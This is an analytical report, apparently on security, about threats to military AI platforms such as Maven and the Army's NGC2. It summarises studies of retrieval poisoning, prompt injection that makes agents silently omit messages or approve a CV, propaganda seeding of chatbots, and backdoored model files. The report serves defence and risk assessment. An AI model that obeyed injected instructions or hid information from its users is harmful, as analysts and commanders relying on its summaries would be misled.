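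The instructions, the question and the documents reach the model as one sequence of tokens. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that a model does not separate instructions from data internally and only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can mark the documents as data, or train the model to prioritize the developer's instructions over any text in a document that looks like an instruction. Both measures help, but the marks are themselves tokens, and the training creates a tendency that the right text can overcome.

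An enemy can mislead the model through text in two ways. The first is false content, such as a document stating that the launchers have left the wood when they haven't. The model performs its task correctly but gives a wrong answer. The second is prompt injection, which changes the task, for example by telling the model to leave the wood out of its summary. A filter that looks for commands may catch the prompt injection but not the false content, which contains no commands.

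### False content

In one experiment, Zou and colleagues chose a set of questions, made up a wrong answer to each, and added five false texts per question to a collection of 2,681,468. They assumed an attacker who could neither read the collection nor query the model. The model still gave the chosen wrong answer to 97% of the questions. The size of the collection offered little protection because the model receives only the few texts ranked most relevant to each question.

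Accurate texts near the top of the search results offer more protection. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that the PoisonedRAG method works only when more of the retrieved texts are false than contain the correct answer. If the software retrieves five texts, two false ones about the wood should fail when the other three are accurate reports on it, but could be enough when nobody else has written about it.

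In *AdversarialCoT* (2026), a single false document misled models that reason step by step, with success rates up to 23% higher than those of earlier methods. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) applies the idea to a model that helps control a network of battlefield devices and looks up its rules in a database. The planted rules ranked high for every type of question an operator might ask, so the attacker did not have to guess the question. However, the attacker needed permission to write to the database.

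Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, examined when a model accepts a single false document. They built an agent that solves computer-security exercises using 8,651 write-ups, and planted others that each made a false claim. Each false write-up took 30 to 60 minutes to write. In 23 selected runs in which the agent had no accurate write-up for comparison, Claude, GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro accepted the false claim every time. But when an agent working through a full exercise found program code that contradicted the claim, it rejected the claim. Claude Opus 4.6 also rejected some claims that the older Opus 4 had accepted.

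Park and colleagues conclude that whether a false report misleads an agent depends largely on what the agent can check it against. Drone video could disprove a report that the vehicles in the wood are tractors. A model's general knowledge might disprove a report that a certain missile can reach a city 3,000 kilometres away, and newer models have more such knowledge. But the agent has nothing that can disprove a report that the launcher crews have orders to move on Thursday. Intelligence reports contain many such claims, because armies collect these reports mainly to learn what they cannot see.

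False database records may mislead language models more easily than false documents. Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle Poisoning*, added false records to a working database of 42 million entries that describes a large body of software. Some of the records described a safety check that did not exist, and an agent that found them concluded that the risk appeared to be under control. The team then put direct questions to nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 30 times each. When the forgeries were moderately skilful, the models accepted the false claims in all 269 valid trials. GPT-5.1 never accepted the false data when the team pasted it into the prompt as text, but always accepted it when it came from a database query.

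Open-ended questions reduced acceptance to between 3% and 55%, depending on the model. An analyst who asks "Is the village empty?" may therefore be easier to mislead than one who asks for everything on file about the village. Acceptance also fell, to between 0% and 25%, when the agents could compare the records with a second source.

A second source is less useful if it only contradicts the first. *WARBENCH* (2026), a set of tests of military decision-making, gave models conflicting reports from seemingly credible sources. Every model's decisions got much worse, because the models tended to pick one report arbitrarily and ignore the conflict. The code in Park and colleagues' exercises could settle such a conflict, but a model with only two conflicting reports about a wood can't tell which is true. An enemy might therefore benefit just by adding a plausible contradiction to a true report.

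### Prompt injection

David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it. He compares this with SQL injection, an attack from the 1990s in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers removed the cause by sending commands and data to the database separately. He thinks prompt injection may never have a similar fix, because a language model does not separate commands from data. Organisations can make attacks less likely and limit the damage, but if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

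He explains how the models work but not how often attacks succeed. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, using a public competition supported by several AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took a harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a model checking a user's email marked a message about a critical deadline as read and left it out of the summary. If the message had reported civilians in the village, the commander's brief would have omitted them with no sign that anything was missing.

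About 3% of the attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was highest, at 4.8%, in scenarios where the model called tools, compared with 2.5% in programming scenarios.

Even the lowest of these rates matters for a platform that processes a large volume of text. Officials say Maven processes 6 million pages a day. If one page in a million contained an injection, an attack would succeed about once a month at a success rate of 0.5%, and every two days at 8.5%.

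A real enemy would have a harder time than the participants, who saw the whole conversation, knew which action to aim for and got immediate feedback. Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They also switched off step-by-step reasoning in most models, which may have weakened them. An enemy writing for a classified network could not see the results, but could practise on public models first. The 44 attacks in their collection that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model, at rates between 44% and 81%. Using different models for different applications therefore gives Maven limited protection against an enemy with good attacks.

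Newer models can be much more resistant. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro and 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But *INFUSE* (2026), published in October, still judged an average of 19.6% of attacked runs compromised. Its models range from the old Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.4, so the average is a poor guide to the best of them. The attacks also interfered with ordinary work, reducing the share of tasks GPT-4o mini completed from 77.5% to 62.6%. Gray Swan, the company that runs the competition, has kept repeating it, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

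### Models that can act

A model that can call tools, meaning programs that search, send or change things, can do harm directly rather than only through the people who read its answers. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker who controls the text could do whatever those tools can do. In Marine Corps Times, Liav Caspi, who served in the Israeli military's cyberwarfare unit, compared the effect to an enemy turning an insider against their own side.

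Maven's assistants already have tools. CSIS describes a 2023 demonstration in which an analyst asks Palantir's assistant about the battlefield, receives proposed courses of action and moves parts of the plan forward in the same interface. In March 2026 Palantir described an agent that takes detections from drone sensors and recommends next steps. Public sources do not make clear how much these agents can do without a person's approval.

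If an assistant could task sensors, a prompt injection in an intercepted message might send the only nearby drone to the wrong valley while enemy launchers left the wood where they were hidden. The platform would have a gap in its video, but no false report for anyone to find later.

A false report could do more lasting damage if an assistant has permission to write to shared records. If the assistant files a summary of the report, the next search may retrieve both, and the model will have two documents that agree. An investigator who deletes the false report will still have to find the summary and anything other assistants have written from it.

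CSIS also describes a Maven portal that tracks the rules for sharing intelligence with foreign partners and automatically sends out releasable products. The portal includes a policy library that runs on a language model. If an intruder planted a false rule in that library, staff might approve a secret report for release, and the software would then send it abroad.

David C passes on a principle for limiting such damage, that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. An assistant reading enemy radio traffic could not then task a drone or change a record. This would be safe, but much of intelligence work consists of reading what enemies and strangers write and acting on it quickly, so the principle would rule out much of what the Pentagon hopes to get from the battle-management agents in Hegseth's strategy.

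### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to reach chatbots by mass publishing is the Pravda network, a group of websites and social media accounts that spread pro-Russian propaganda. It mostly republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 150 web domains aimed at 49 countries in an audit carried by the AI Incident Database. The database also cites an estimate that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. In *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, the American Sunlight Project, a research group, recalls finding the sites so awkward for people to use that it suspected they were meant for machines. It calls the tactic "LLM grooming".

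Audits have produced different results on how well the tactic works. According to Lawfare, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots in March 2025 and reported that they repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study, found a much lower rate. It put 13 questions to four chatbots in April 2025, from Manchester and Bern, and repeated them to get 416 answers. Of these, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning or as one side of a disputed story. The German broadcaster NDR later ran 30 queries, and only two produced answers that named the network as a source, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty*.

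*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, published by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) in October 2026, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites cover and mainstream media don't. Each model repeated a false or contested claim in about 70% of 128 answers, the highest rate of all. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Asked eight times, Mistral sometimes denied it, sometimes reported it as a Russian claim and sometimes stated it as fact. In the answer GDI quotes from Claude, it attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation.

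Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. GDI's 70% includes answers that repeated a claim without presenting it as true. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. According to the peer-reviewed study, NewsGuard also counted claims that a chatbot had flagged together with those it had simply repeated. But 20% is still four times the peer-reviewed study's 5%, and the choice of topics doesn't obviously explain the difference, since ten of that study's 13 questions were also narrow. The researchers tested different models more than a year apart, which may explain the difference as much as anything about Russia does.

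They also disagree about the cause. According to the peer-reviewed study, the cause is data voids, topics on which good sources are scarce. The study argues that successful grooming would affect answers to all kinds of questions, but almost all of the 34 references to Pravda sites came in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. This is good evidence against a general corruption of the chatbots but weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation, because an enemy who understood retrieval would publish on topics with few accurate sources. The study acknowledges that somebody can create a data void on purpose.

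A much larger study suggests that the language of a question also matters. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), written for NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga, analysed 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. About 35% of the answers in Russian cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with about 10% in English and 4% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the citations of such sources, and most of the rest were to overt Russian state media and institutions. These sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, so a lack of better sources cannot be the whole explanation. However, the answers were generally factual and the share of hostile sources did not rise before the election, which suggests that the pattern reflects how the assistants normally retrieve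 sources more than a coordinated campaign.

There is evidence that Russian contractors want to influence AI systems, whether or not the Pravda network succeeds in doing so. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarises a Bloomberg report on leaked plans by the Social Design Agency, a company under Western sanctions. One operation aimed at Germany involved more than 200,000 web pages and monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. The quotas are better evidence of intent than of success, because contractors have reason to impress their clients.

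### Open-source intelligence on a classified network

These percentages do not apply to a classified platform. The audits tested consumer chatbots that search the web, using questions the researchers had chosen. A military analyst would often have drone video, satellite pictures and intercepts to check a false article against. Recent video of Volnoye, for example, could contradict the Russian defence ministry's claim. But military questions are often narrow, and the local sources may be in the enemy's language. A query in Russian about a small village near the front combines the conditions under which civilian assistants did worst.

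A classified network that is cut off from the internet can still contain public falsehoods, because people bring public material into it. Once an analyst has copied the claim about Volnoye into a military report, a later search may retrieve the report without the claim's original source. Claude's warning that nobody had confirmed the capture would help only if the analyst copied that too. A wrong report can be dangerous even when no enemy is known to be behind it, as in the near-boarding of the Chinese merchant ship.

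Isolation stops some prompt injections. An injection that tries to send files to an outside address will fail if the network cannot reach that address, but one that makes a model omit a report from a summary can still work because it needs no outside connection.

Chinese officers have similar worries about their own systems. According to *Artificial Eyes*, by Recorded Future, a company that studies security threats, the Chinese military is likely using DeepSeek's models for intelligence, and a contractor says it has supplied one for open-source intelligence. Researchers at China's Academy of Military Science warned in 2023 that rivals could use AI to forge technical documents and mislead analysts. Recorded Future expects that Chinese counterintelligence could do the same to the West.

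Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, worries about the loss of trust as well as the fakes themselves. In Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, he says that simple AI tools are undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. He adds that the government is working to protect its data from the attacks it expects from AI agents. A counterintelligence official told the same outlet that every source will become increasingly suspect.

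That suspicion can make genuine reports much less useful. In the earlier example, harmless sites produced a report only 10% of the time, and three independent reports raised the probability of a hostile site to about 91%. If easily made forgeries increased that rate to 50%, the same three reports would raise the probability to only about 7%. A commander would usually be right to ignore them but would sometimes miss real launchers.

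## How exposed are the software, the suppliers and the user accounts?

Someone who steals a password can do whatever the account's owner can, including editing target records if the owner has permission, without having to forge a report or disguise a vehicle. Such intrusions are much older than AI, but decision-support platforms give intruders more to gain because they connect systems that armed forces used to keep separate. Each connected system brings its own unpatched software and careless users, and an intruder who gets in through the weakest one may be able to reach data from all the others.

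Commanders had good reason to want the systems joined, because separate systems slowed them down. Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, complained that its data was "siloed in all these different places", according to GovCIO's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*. But separation also stops intruders from moving between systems, so a joined platform needs internal barriers to replace the old ones.

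The Marine Corps had about 5,500 Maven users in one month of summer 2026. If each user had a 1 in 1,000 chance of having their password stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be over 99%, and the likely number would be five or six. Limiting each account to 2% of the records would mean that six thefts exposed at most 12% of them, whereas a single theft would expose them all if every account had full access.

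### The Army's NGC2 prototype

The best-documented example of missing barriers is Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which replaces the Army's separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace with one shared body of data. Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, won a $100 million contract in 2025 to build a prototype with partners including Palantir and Microsoft, and had a version working in a field test eight weeks later.

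In an internal memo dated 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology chief responsible for authorising Anduril and Palantir's prototype battlefield communication system, wrote that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, reported for Reuters that any authorised user could open all the applications and data, regardless of their clearance or what their job required, and that the system kept no log of what they did. Chiulli added that the Army could not verify that the software was secure. An adversary might therefore gain lasting access that nobody could detect.

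The lack of logs made the open access more dangerous. Suppose an intruder uses a stolen account to alter 12 of a platform's 10,000 target records, and an analyst needs 15 minutes to recheck each one. With a log of the account's changes, the analyst can recheck the altered records in three hours. Without a log, analysts have to either spend 2,500 hours rechecking every record or stop trusting the database.

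The prototype also hosted other companies' applications that had not been through the Army's security assessment. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three more had over 200 flaws each that still needed assessing. These figures show how much assessment remained when the applications were already on the platform. The number of flaws an attacker could use may be smaller, because someone has to examine each one to find out whether it is real and whether an attacker could reach it. Pomerleau, who first reported the memo, quotes Chiulli's explanation in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that there seemed to be "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

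#### The replies

Anduril told Reuters that the memo was an "outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, then the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said in a statement that the memo was part of a process for sorting and reducing vulnerabilities (BNN Bloomberg, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*).

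Collins (2025), in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*, claimed slightly more than Garciga did. Garciga told Reuters that the Army had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks, and that he thought one application still had some vulnerabilities.

These replies don't contradict the memo. Palantir spoke about its own product, while much of Chiulli's criticism concerned other companies' applications and the lack of control over users across the whole prototype. A security review of an eight-week-old prototype is meant to find serious faults, and the Army deserves credit for its own official's blunt memo. But the only public evidence that the repairs worked is statements from Garciga and the companies. The faults mattered in practice because soldiers had used the system to fire 26 live howitzer missions by the end of that September.

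Writing the memo doesn't seem to have hurt Chiulli's career. A photo caption in the U.S. Army's *NETCOM showcases capabilities at TechNet Augusta 2026* (2026) identifies Chiulli as the Army's acting chief information officer.

#### NGC2 in 2026

Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* reported that, by August 2026, NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors in one interface. Joe Welch, who is in charge of the programme, said every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it. Security teams keep scanning the applications afterwards, and the Army has turned away vendors that could not meet its requirements. The Washington Times (2026) reported that a large exercise planned for May would include cyberattacks and electronic warfare, with soldiers running the system largely by themselves.

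In one recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in an application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether an attacker had compromised it. Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel, who described the incident to Axios, did not say what they found. Even so, this is progress on the criticism in the memo that the Army couldn't see what was happening on its own platform.

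Quarantine defends against software that behaves strangely, but an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and edits a record through the ordinary form may not look strange. When an application is quarantined automatically during battle, soldiers lose it whether or not the alarm was justified. An enemy who learned what sets off the alarm might try to make the platform shut down its own tools.

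The Army is now extending the system to more units. *Army Modernization* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives a tentative goal of reaching 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032. It also cites an early 2026 Army test report that left a review of system vulnerabilities to later tests. In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), Army Secretary Dan Driscoll, like Hegseth, said that moving too slowly is the greater risk.

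All these units will share one data layer, the part of NGC2 that supplies information to the applications. DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* reports that this layer will combine Anduril's Lattice software with Palantir's Foundry. Sharing it lets the Army repair a flaw once for all of them. Until then, every division has the flaw, and an attacker who has learned to exploit it against the division in Colorado can also use it against the one in Hawaii.

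### How an intrusion becomes an attack on data

In the example of the launchers in the wood, an intruder who can edit the platform's records could cause a wrong strike or prevent a right one. They could change the launchers' coordinates, mark the target as already destroyed, or delete the entry that lists a nearby building as a clinic. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, and the file would be false even if the vision model worked perfectly and the language model summarised the file accurately.

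For most enemies, editing a record would be a better use of effort than poisoning a model. The fine-tuning experiments described earlier needed about a thousand bad examples to plant a hidden behaviour, and the attacker usually couldn't tell whether it had worked. An edited record takes effect the next time somebody opens it, and the intruder can read it back to check. The intruder can also limit the edit to a single building on a single day.

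Some edits are much easier to catch than others. If the intruder changes the launchers' recorded location to an empty field, live video will show that the field is empty. Video is less help in checking a building's purpose or how many people are asleep inside. The information on file for the school in Minab was outdated, and an enemy's false entry could look exactly like an entry that nobody had updated.

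An intruder who can only read the platform's data has less power than one who can change it, but can still help to corrupt it. Most of the deceptions in earlier sections are harder to carry out because the enemy does not know what the platform can detect. An intruder can find out which valley has only one sensor, when the next radar satellite passes and whether analysts believed last week's decoys, which can make any later deception more likely to succeed.

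#### Insiders

Insiders already have access that an intruder would need to steal. In the NGC2 prototype of September 2025, they had access to everything, and Chiulli warned that any user could misuse classified information. Insiders also include people outside the armed forces, such as the engineers who maintain the applications from NGC2's 60 vendors and the staff of the model companies.

Adding users increases the number of malicious insiders, even if new users are as loyal as existing ones. If one user in 10,000 worked for an enemy, Maven would have had about two malicious insiders among its 20,000 users in May 2025, and about eight among the 80,000 users that CSIS estimated for a year later.

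Logs deter insider attacks and help investigators, but they can't reveal motive. If an authorised analyst swapped two digits of a target's coordinates, the log entry would look the same whether the change was a mistake or sabotage.

### Components, updates and model files

Software companies usually build much of a program from components that other people maintain, often volunteers, and one popular component may be used in dozens of applications. Sixty vendors can therefore bring in hundreds of other suppliers with whom the Army has no contract. Maven also takes in outside software. CSIS describes a Palantir example from March 2026 in which another company's AI system detected objects and Maven passed the detections to its assistants for analysis. Anyone who had compromised that system could have put false objects on Maven's map without breaching Maven itself.

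AI has made it much easier to find flaws in all this software, and the number of publicly recorded vulnerabilities keeps rising. Fixing a flaw takes longer than finding one, because a component's maintainers have to confirm the flaw, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else. A military platform built from common components can therefore have more known flaws than its maintainers can quickly fix, and an enemy with a good model can search for the same flaws.

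Faster software updates fix known flaws sooner, but they also let an attacker who has broken into a supplier's systems and tampered with an update reach every customer sooner. In October 2025 Garciga said that the Army might soon give Palantir's cloud service, on which NGC2 relies, a "continuous authority to operate", which would let the company deliver updates more quickly. Sending each update to one division first would limit the damage from a tampered update, but the other divisions would keep the old flaw for longer.

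#### Tampered model files

A trained model reaches its user as a file of parameters, often billions of numbers. An attacker who can replace that file can install a model with a backdoor, without the difficulty of getting bad examples into someone else's training set. Nobody could see the difference by reading the numbers. Some file formats can also contain code that runs when the user loads the model, so a tampered file may compromise the computer too.

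A publisher can guard against substitution with a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from the entire file. Altering even one parameter changes the code. The publisher digitally signs the hash, and the customer recalculates it on arrival and compares the two. A match is strong evidence that the file is the one the publisher released. The check cannot detect corrupted training data or changes an intruder made to the model before the publisher signed it. It is particularly useful for open-weight models such as Nemotron, because anyone may download one, change it and distribute the result under a similar name.

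### Dependence on one model vendor

When the Pentagon decided in early 2026 to remove Anthropic's models, no other leading commercial model was working on its classified networks. Vincent reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, has called relying on a single vendor a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. He gave the example of a vendor falling behind its competitors. A vendor could also go bankrupt, lose its data centres in an attack or discover a backdoor in its model.

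On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the order applied to systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence, and to contractors' work for the Pentagon. Only Davies could grant exceptions, and only for critical operations with no viable alternative. She warned that adversaries could exploit vulnerabilities, posing potentially catastrophic risks to troops.

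Michael explained the risk differently in The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*, saying that the designation came from Anthropic's restrictions on use and that a company's policy preferences, once built into a model, pollute the supply chain. This concern is about a supplier's own choices and involves no enemy. Judge Rita Lin, who ruled for Anthropic in August, called the government's record "slim" in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The appeals court upheld the designation in September by a two-to-one vote, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

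Michael's argument does raise a general security concern. Whoever trains a model decides how it behaves, and military users may discover a refusal or a bias only when they need an answer. This is also true of the models that replaced Claude.

The replacement is also a rare measure of how long the Pentagon takes to change a model that people depend on. In mid-March its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month just to begin moving the operations against Iran to something else, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. Davies's 180-day deadline passed on 2 September. About a week later, Michael said the transition was roughly 90% complete. On 5 October, 213 days after the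 order, the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using the products.

For most of that time, American forces were fighting a war with software that their own department had officially labelled an unacceptable risk. If investigators had found a backdoor, the Pentagon might have switched the model off the same day, losing a tool that people familiar with its use described to the BBC as critical for sorting information, according to MyJoyOnline. An enemy might therefore gain almost as much from a believable rumour of a backdoor as from a real one.

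Replacing a model in a hurry is risky, because the new one needs security reviews before it may run on a classified network, and wartime pressure to shorten them would be strong. Scientific American notes that every model fails in its own ways, so users who have learned over months when to doubt one model have to start again with the next.

The Pentagon now uses several vendors, which is much better for continuity but can be worse for integrity. Suppose each of three models has a 5% chance of a serious hidden fault, independently of the others. The chance that all three have one, leaving the Pentagon with no sound substitute, is about one in 8,000. The chance that at least one has a fault is about 14%, compared with 5% for a single model. If different applications use different models, some users would then be relying on the faulty one. The one-in-8,000 figure is too low if the models share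 training data or suppliers.

### Data centres and links

Bresnick and Probasco expect enemies to attack the data centres and cables that military AI depends on. However well its data is protected, a platform that runs on a distant data centre stops being useful if the centre is destroyed or the connection fails. The Army is responding by putting some of the computing near the front. *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) describes new equipment that includes portable satellite antennas, servers that process data in the field and tools that manage network traffic automatically.

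However, using NGC2 near the front can expose a unit to attack, because the unit has to transmit to share its data. Lawrence notes that in Ukraine even a faint radio signal can bring an attack within minutes. The Army is trying to make command posts smaller and quicker to move for this reason. A unit that stays silent is safer, but its information about the battle goes out of date, and so does everyone else's information about the unit.

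The system had connection problems even without a real enemy when about 10,000 soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division tested it in the Mojave Desert in July 2026. DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026) reports that equipment overheated and connections dropped fairly often, and that some applications did not show all the data soldiers needed. Soldiers cooled some antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Axios reports that others kept whiteboard maps as a backup because they were still learning to use their tablets. These maps would also help if an enemy cut the network.

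A lost connection can also produce false information without anyone changing a record. If a friendly column drives at 40 kilometres an hour and loses its connection for 15 minutes, it may be 10 kilometres from its position on the map. A commander who can see that the position is 15 minutes old will allow for this. But if the display does not show the age of the data, or the approver sees only a one-page brief, an enemy can make part of the map false by jamming the connection, without entering the system.

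## Do standard cybersecurity controls cover these attacks?

The Pentagon already had controls for the worst faults in the NGC2 prototype, which let accounts open everything and kept no record of what their users did. A control is a safeguard or procedure that an assessor can check, such as a limit on who may edit a target record. The Pentagon takes most of its controls from a catalogue that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's standards laboratory, publishes for federal agencies. Most of the technical controls concern who can reach a system, whether anyone has altered it and whether its software has flaws. A decoy such as a wooden launcher can mislead the system without unauthorized access, tampering or a software flaw.

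### What the main controls check

Access control checks each request against the permissions of the account that makes it. Under zero trust, the software checks the user, device and permissions at every request, even from inside the network. These controls might stop an analyst who works on one valley from opening or changing another division's target records. But if the analyst has permission to change a record, they won't stop the analyst from entering a wrong coordinate.

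Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. It protects a satellite picture sent from the company to the analyst, or a target list on a stolen disk, but it cannot detect that a picture shows a decoy.

A digital signature protects any file the same way it protects the model files described earlier. A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since the holder of the key signed it.

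Network separation prevents outsiders from connecting to a classified system, but staff can still transfer false material from public sources onto it, as in the Volnoye example.

Code scanners search software for known kinds of mistakes, such as a form that would run typed text as a command, and compare installed versions with public lists of vulnerabilities. A software bill of materials lists every component in a program. NGC2 combines more than 40 applications, so when someone finds a flaw in a common component, the Army can use these component lists to look up which applications contain it.

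Logs rarely prevent an attack, but they make the repair much quicker, as in the example of the 12 altered target records.

### The Risk Management Framework

The Pentagon uses the Risk Management Framework to decide which of these controls a system needs and whether it has them. Under the framework, no system may begin operating until an authorising official, a senior person accountable for the risk, approves it.

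The system's owner first identifies what information the system will hold and rates how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do. A higher rating brings more controls. A database of targets should rate high on integrity, because a false entry could kill people. The owner then selects the controls and puts them in place, and an assessor tests whether they work. The authorising official reads the results and approves the system, approves it with conditions or refuses. Remaining faults go onto a plan with dates for fixing them, and monitoring continues after approval.

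An approval therefore means that a named person has accepted the remaining risk, which may be large. Giving someone that responsibility is useful. Chiulli, an official who held it, wrote the memo on NGC2 that led the Army to begin repairs.

The process is slow, and the Pentagon and Congress have both tried to speed it up. In September 2025 the Department of War (2025) announced a new five-phase Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which emphasises continuous monitoring and defence "at operational speed". The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains that the act also orders mandatory timelines for officials who authorise cloud services. Continuous monitoring improves defence against threats that change from day to day, such as newly published software flaws. It adds little against a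 backdoor that was already in the model when it was approved and has produced nothing unusual since.

### Which attacks the controls stop

The ratings below assume that every control is in place and working, which was far from true of NGC2 in September 2025. They are based on how the controls work rather than on a trial on a military platform.

| Attack | Result | What helps | What gets past |
|---|---|---|---|
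| Intruder with a stolen password edits a target record | Partly stopped | Second login factor, limits on each account, logs | An edit that the account's owner is allowed to make |
| Insider edits a target record | Partly stopped | Second approver, logs | A false entry that looks routine |
| Someone alters a file on its way to the platform | Stopped | Signatures, encryption | Changes that happened before signing |
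| Someone swaps a model file after its release | Stopped | Signatures and hashes | Nothing, as long as the signing key is safe |
| Genuine supplier delivers a tampered update | Partly stopped | Code scans, monitoring | Well-hidden code that the supplier has signed |
| Attacker exploits a flaw in a component | Partly stopped | Code scans, component lists | Unpublished flaws, and known ones awaiting repair |
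| Poisoned web text reaches a commercial model | Missed | None of the controls | All of it |
| Outside labeller gives false labels | Missed | Logs help only with the clean-up | Labels from anyone with permission to label |
| Enemy poisons classified training data | Partly stopped | Network separation, access limits | A cleared insider, or lies in intercepted messages |
| Decoys, camouflage and printed patterns | Missed | None of the controls | All of them |
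| False navigation signals | Partly stopped | Encrypted signals, on military receivers | Signals aimed at civilian ships |
| False position reports from ships | Missed | None, since AIS does not verify the sender | All of them |
| Forged satellite picture | Partly stopped | The satellite company's signature | Pictures that arrive through the press or the web |
| False document reaches a language model | Missed | Access limits, if the enemy has to break in to plant it | Anything that arrives by an ordinary route |
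| Prompt injection | Partly stopped | Limits on the model's tools, network separation | Text that changes or shortens a summary |
| Jamming, or an attack on a data centre | Partly stopped | Backups, servers near the front | Old positions that look current |

In all five rows marked "missed", the enemy uses a route already open to it. A labeller has permission to label, a captain has permission to broadcast, and anyone can put up a web page or a plywood launcher. The controls work much better when the enemy has to break in.

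Access limits and logs are a stronger defence than they may seem, because an enemy who can edit a target record has little reason to poison a model. If these controls make editing too risky, the enemy has to use methods with less certain results.

Requiring a second person to approve each change is especially effective. If, as assumed earlier, one user in 10,000 works for an enemy, about two of Maven's 20,000 users would be malicious. If the software picked the second approver at random from all the other users, an insider's chance of drawing the one accomplice would be one in 19,999. An intruder with one stolen password would face a similar obstacle. However, this control depends on the second approver checking the change, and someone who approves 200 routine edits a day may not look closely at any of them.

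### What a signature proves, and what a code scan reads

Write m for a file, H for the hash function, k for the sender's private key, which nobody else holds, and K for the matching public key, which anyone may use to check a signature. The sender calculates a signature s, and the recipient checks it:

s = Sign(k, H(m))

accept m if Verify(K, H(m), s) is true

The signature check uses only the file, the keys and the signature, so drone images of a real launcher and a plywood decoy both pass. In the odds calculation used earlier to fuse reports, a valid signature therefore has a factor of 1 and leaves the probability that the launcher is real unchanged.

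The value of checking signatures depends on how an enemy attacks, because the check catches pictures altered in transit but not genuine pictures of decoys. If 80 of 1,000 pictures show decoys and an intruder altered another 20 in transit, removing the altered ones lowers the share of misleading pictures from 10% to about 8%. If the numbers were reversed, the share would fall to about 2%. The evidence from Ukraine and the Gulf is mostly of staged scenes and false broadcasts rather than pictures altered in transit.

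Code scanning can miss a backdoor for a different reason. A trained classifier consists of a program and a file of numbers called parameters. A clean copy of the vehicle classifier and a backdoored copy can run exactly the same program and differ only in their parameters, so a scanner that reads the program finds no difference between them. It may find a malicious command hidden in the model file, because that is also code, but the backdoor's rule, "call it a truck if there is a white cross on the roof", is not written anywhere as an instruction. A component list would likewise name the model and its version correctly without showing what the model had learned.

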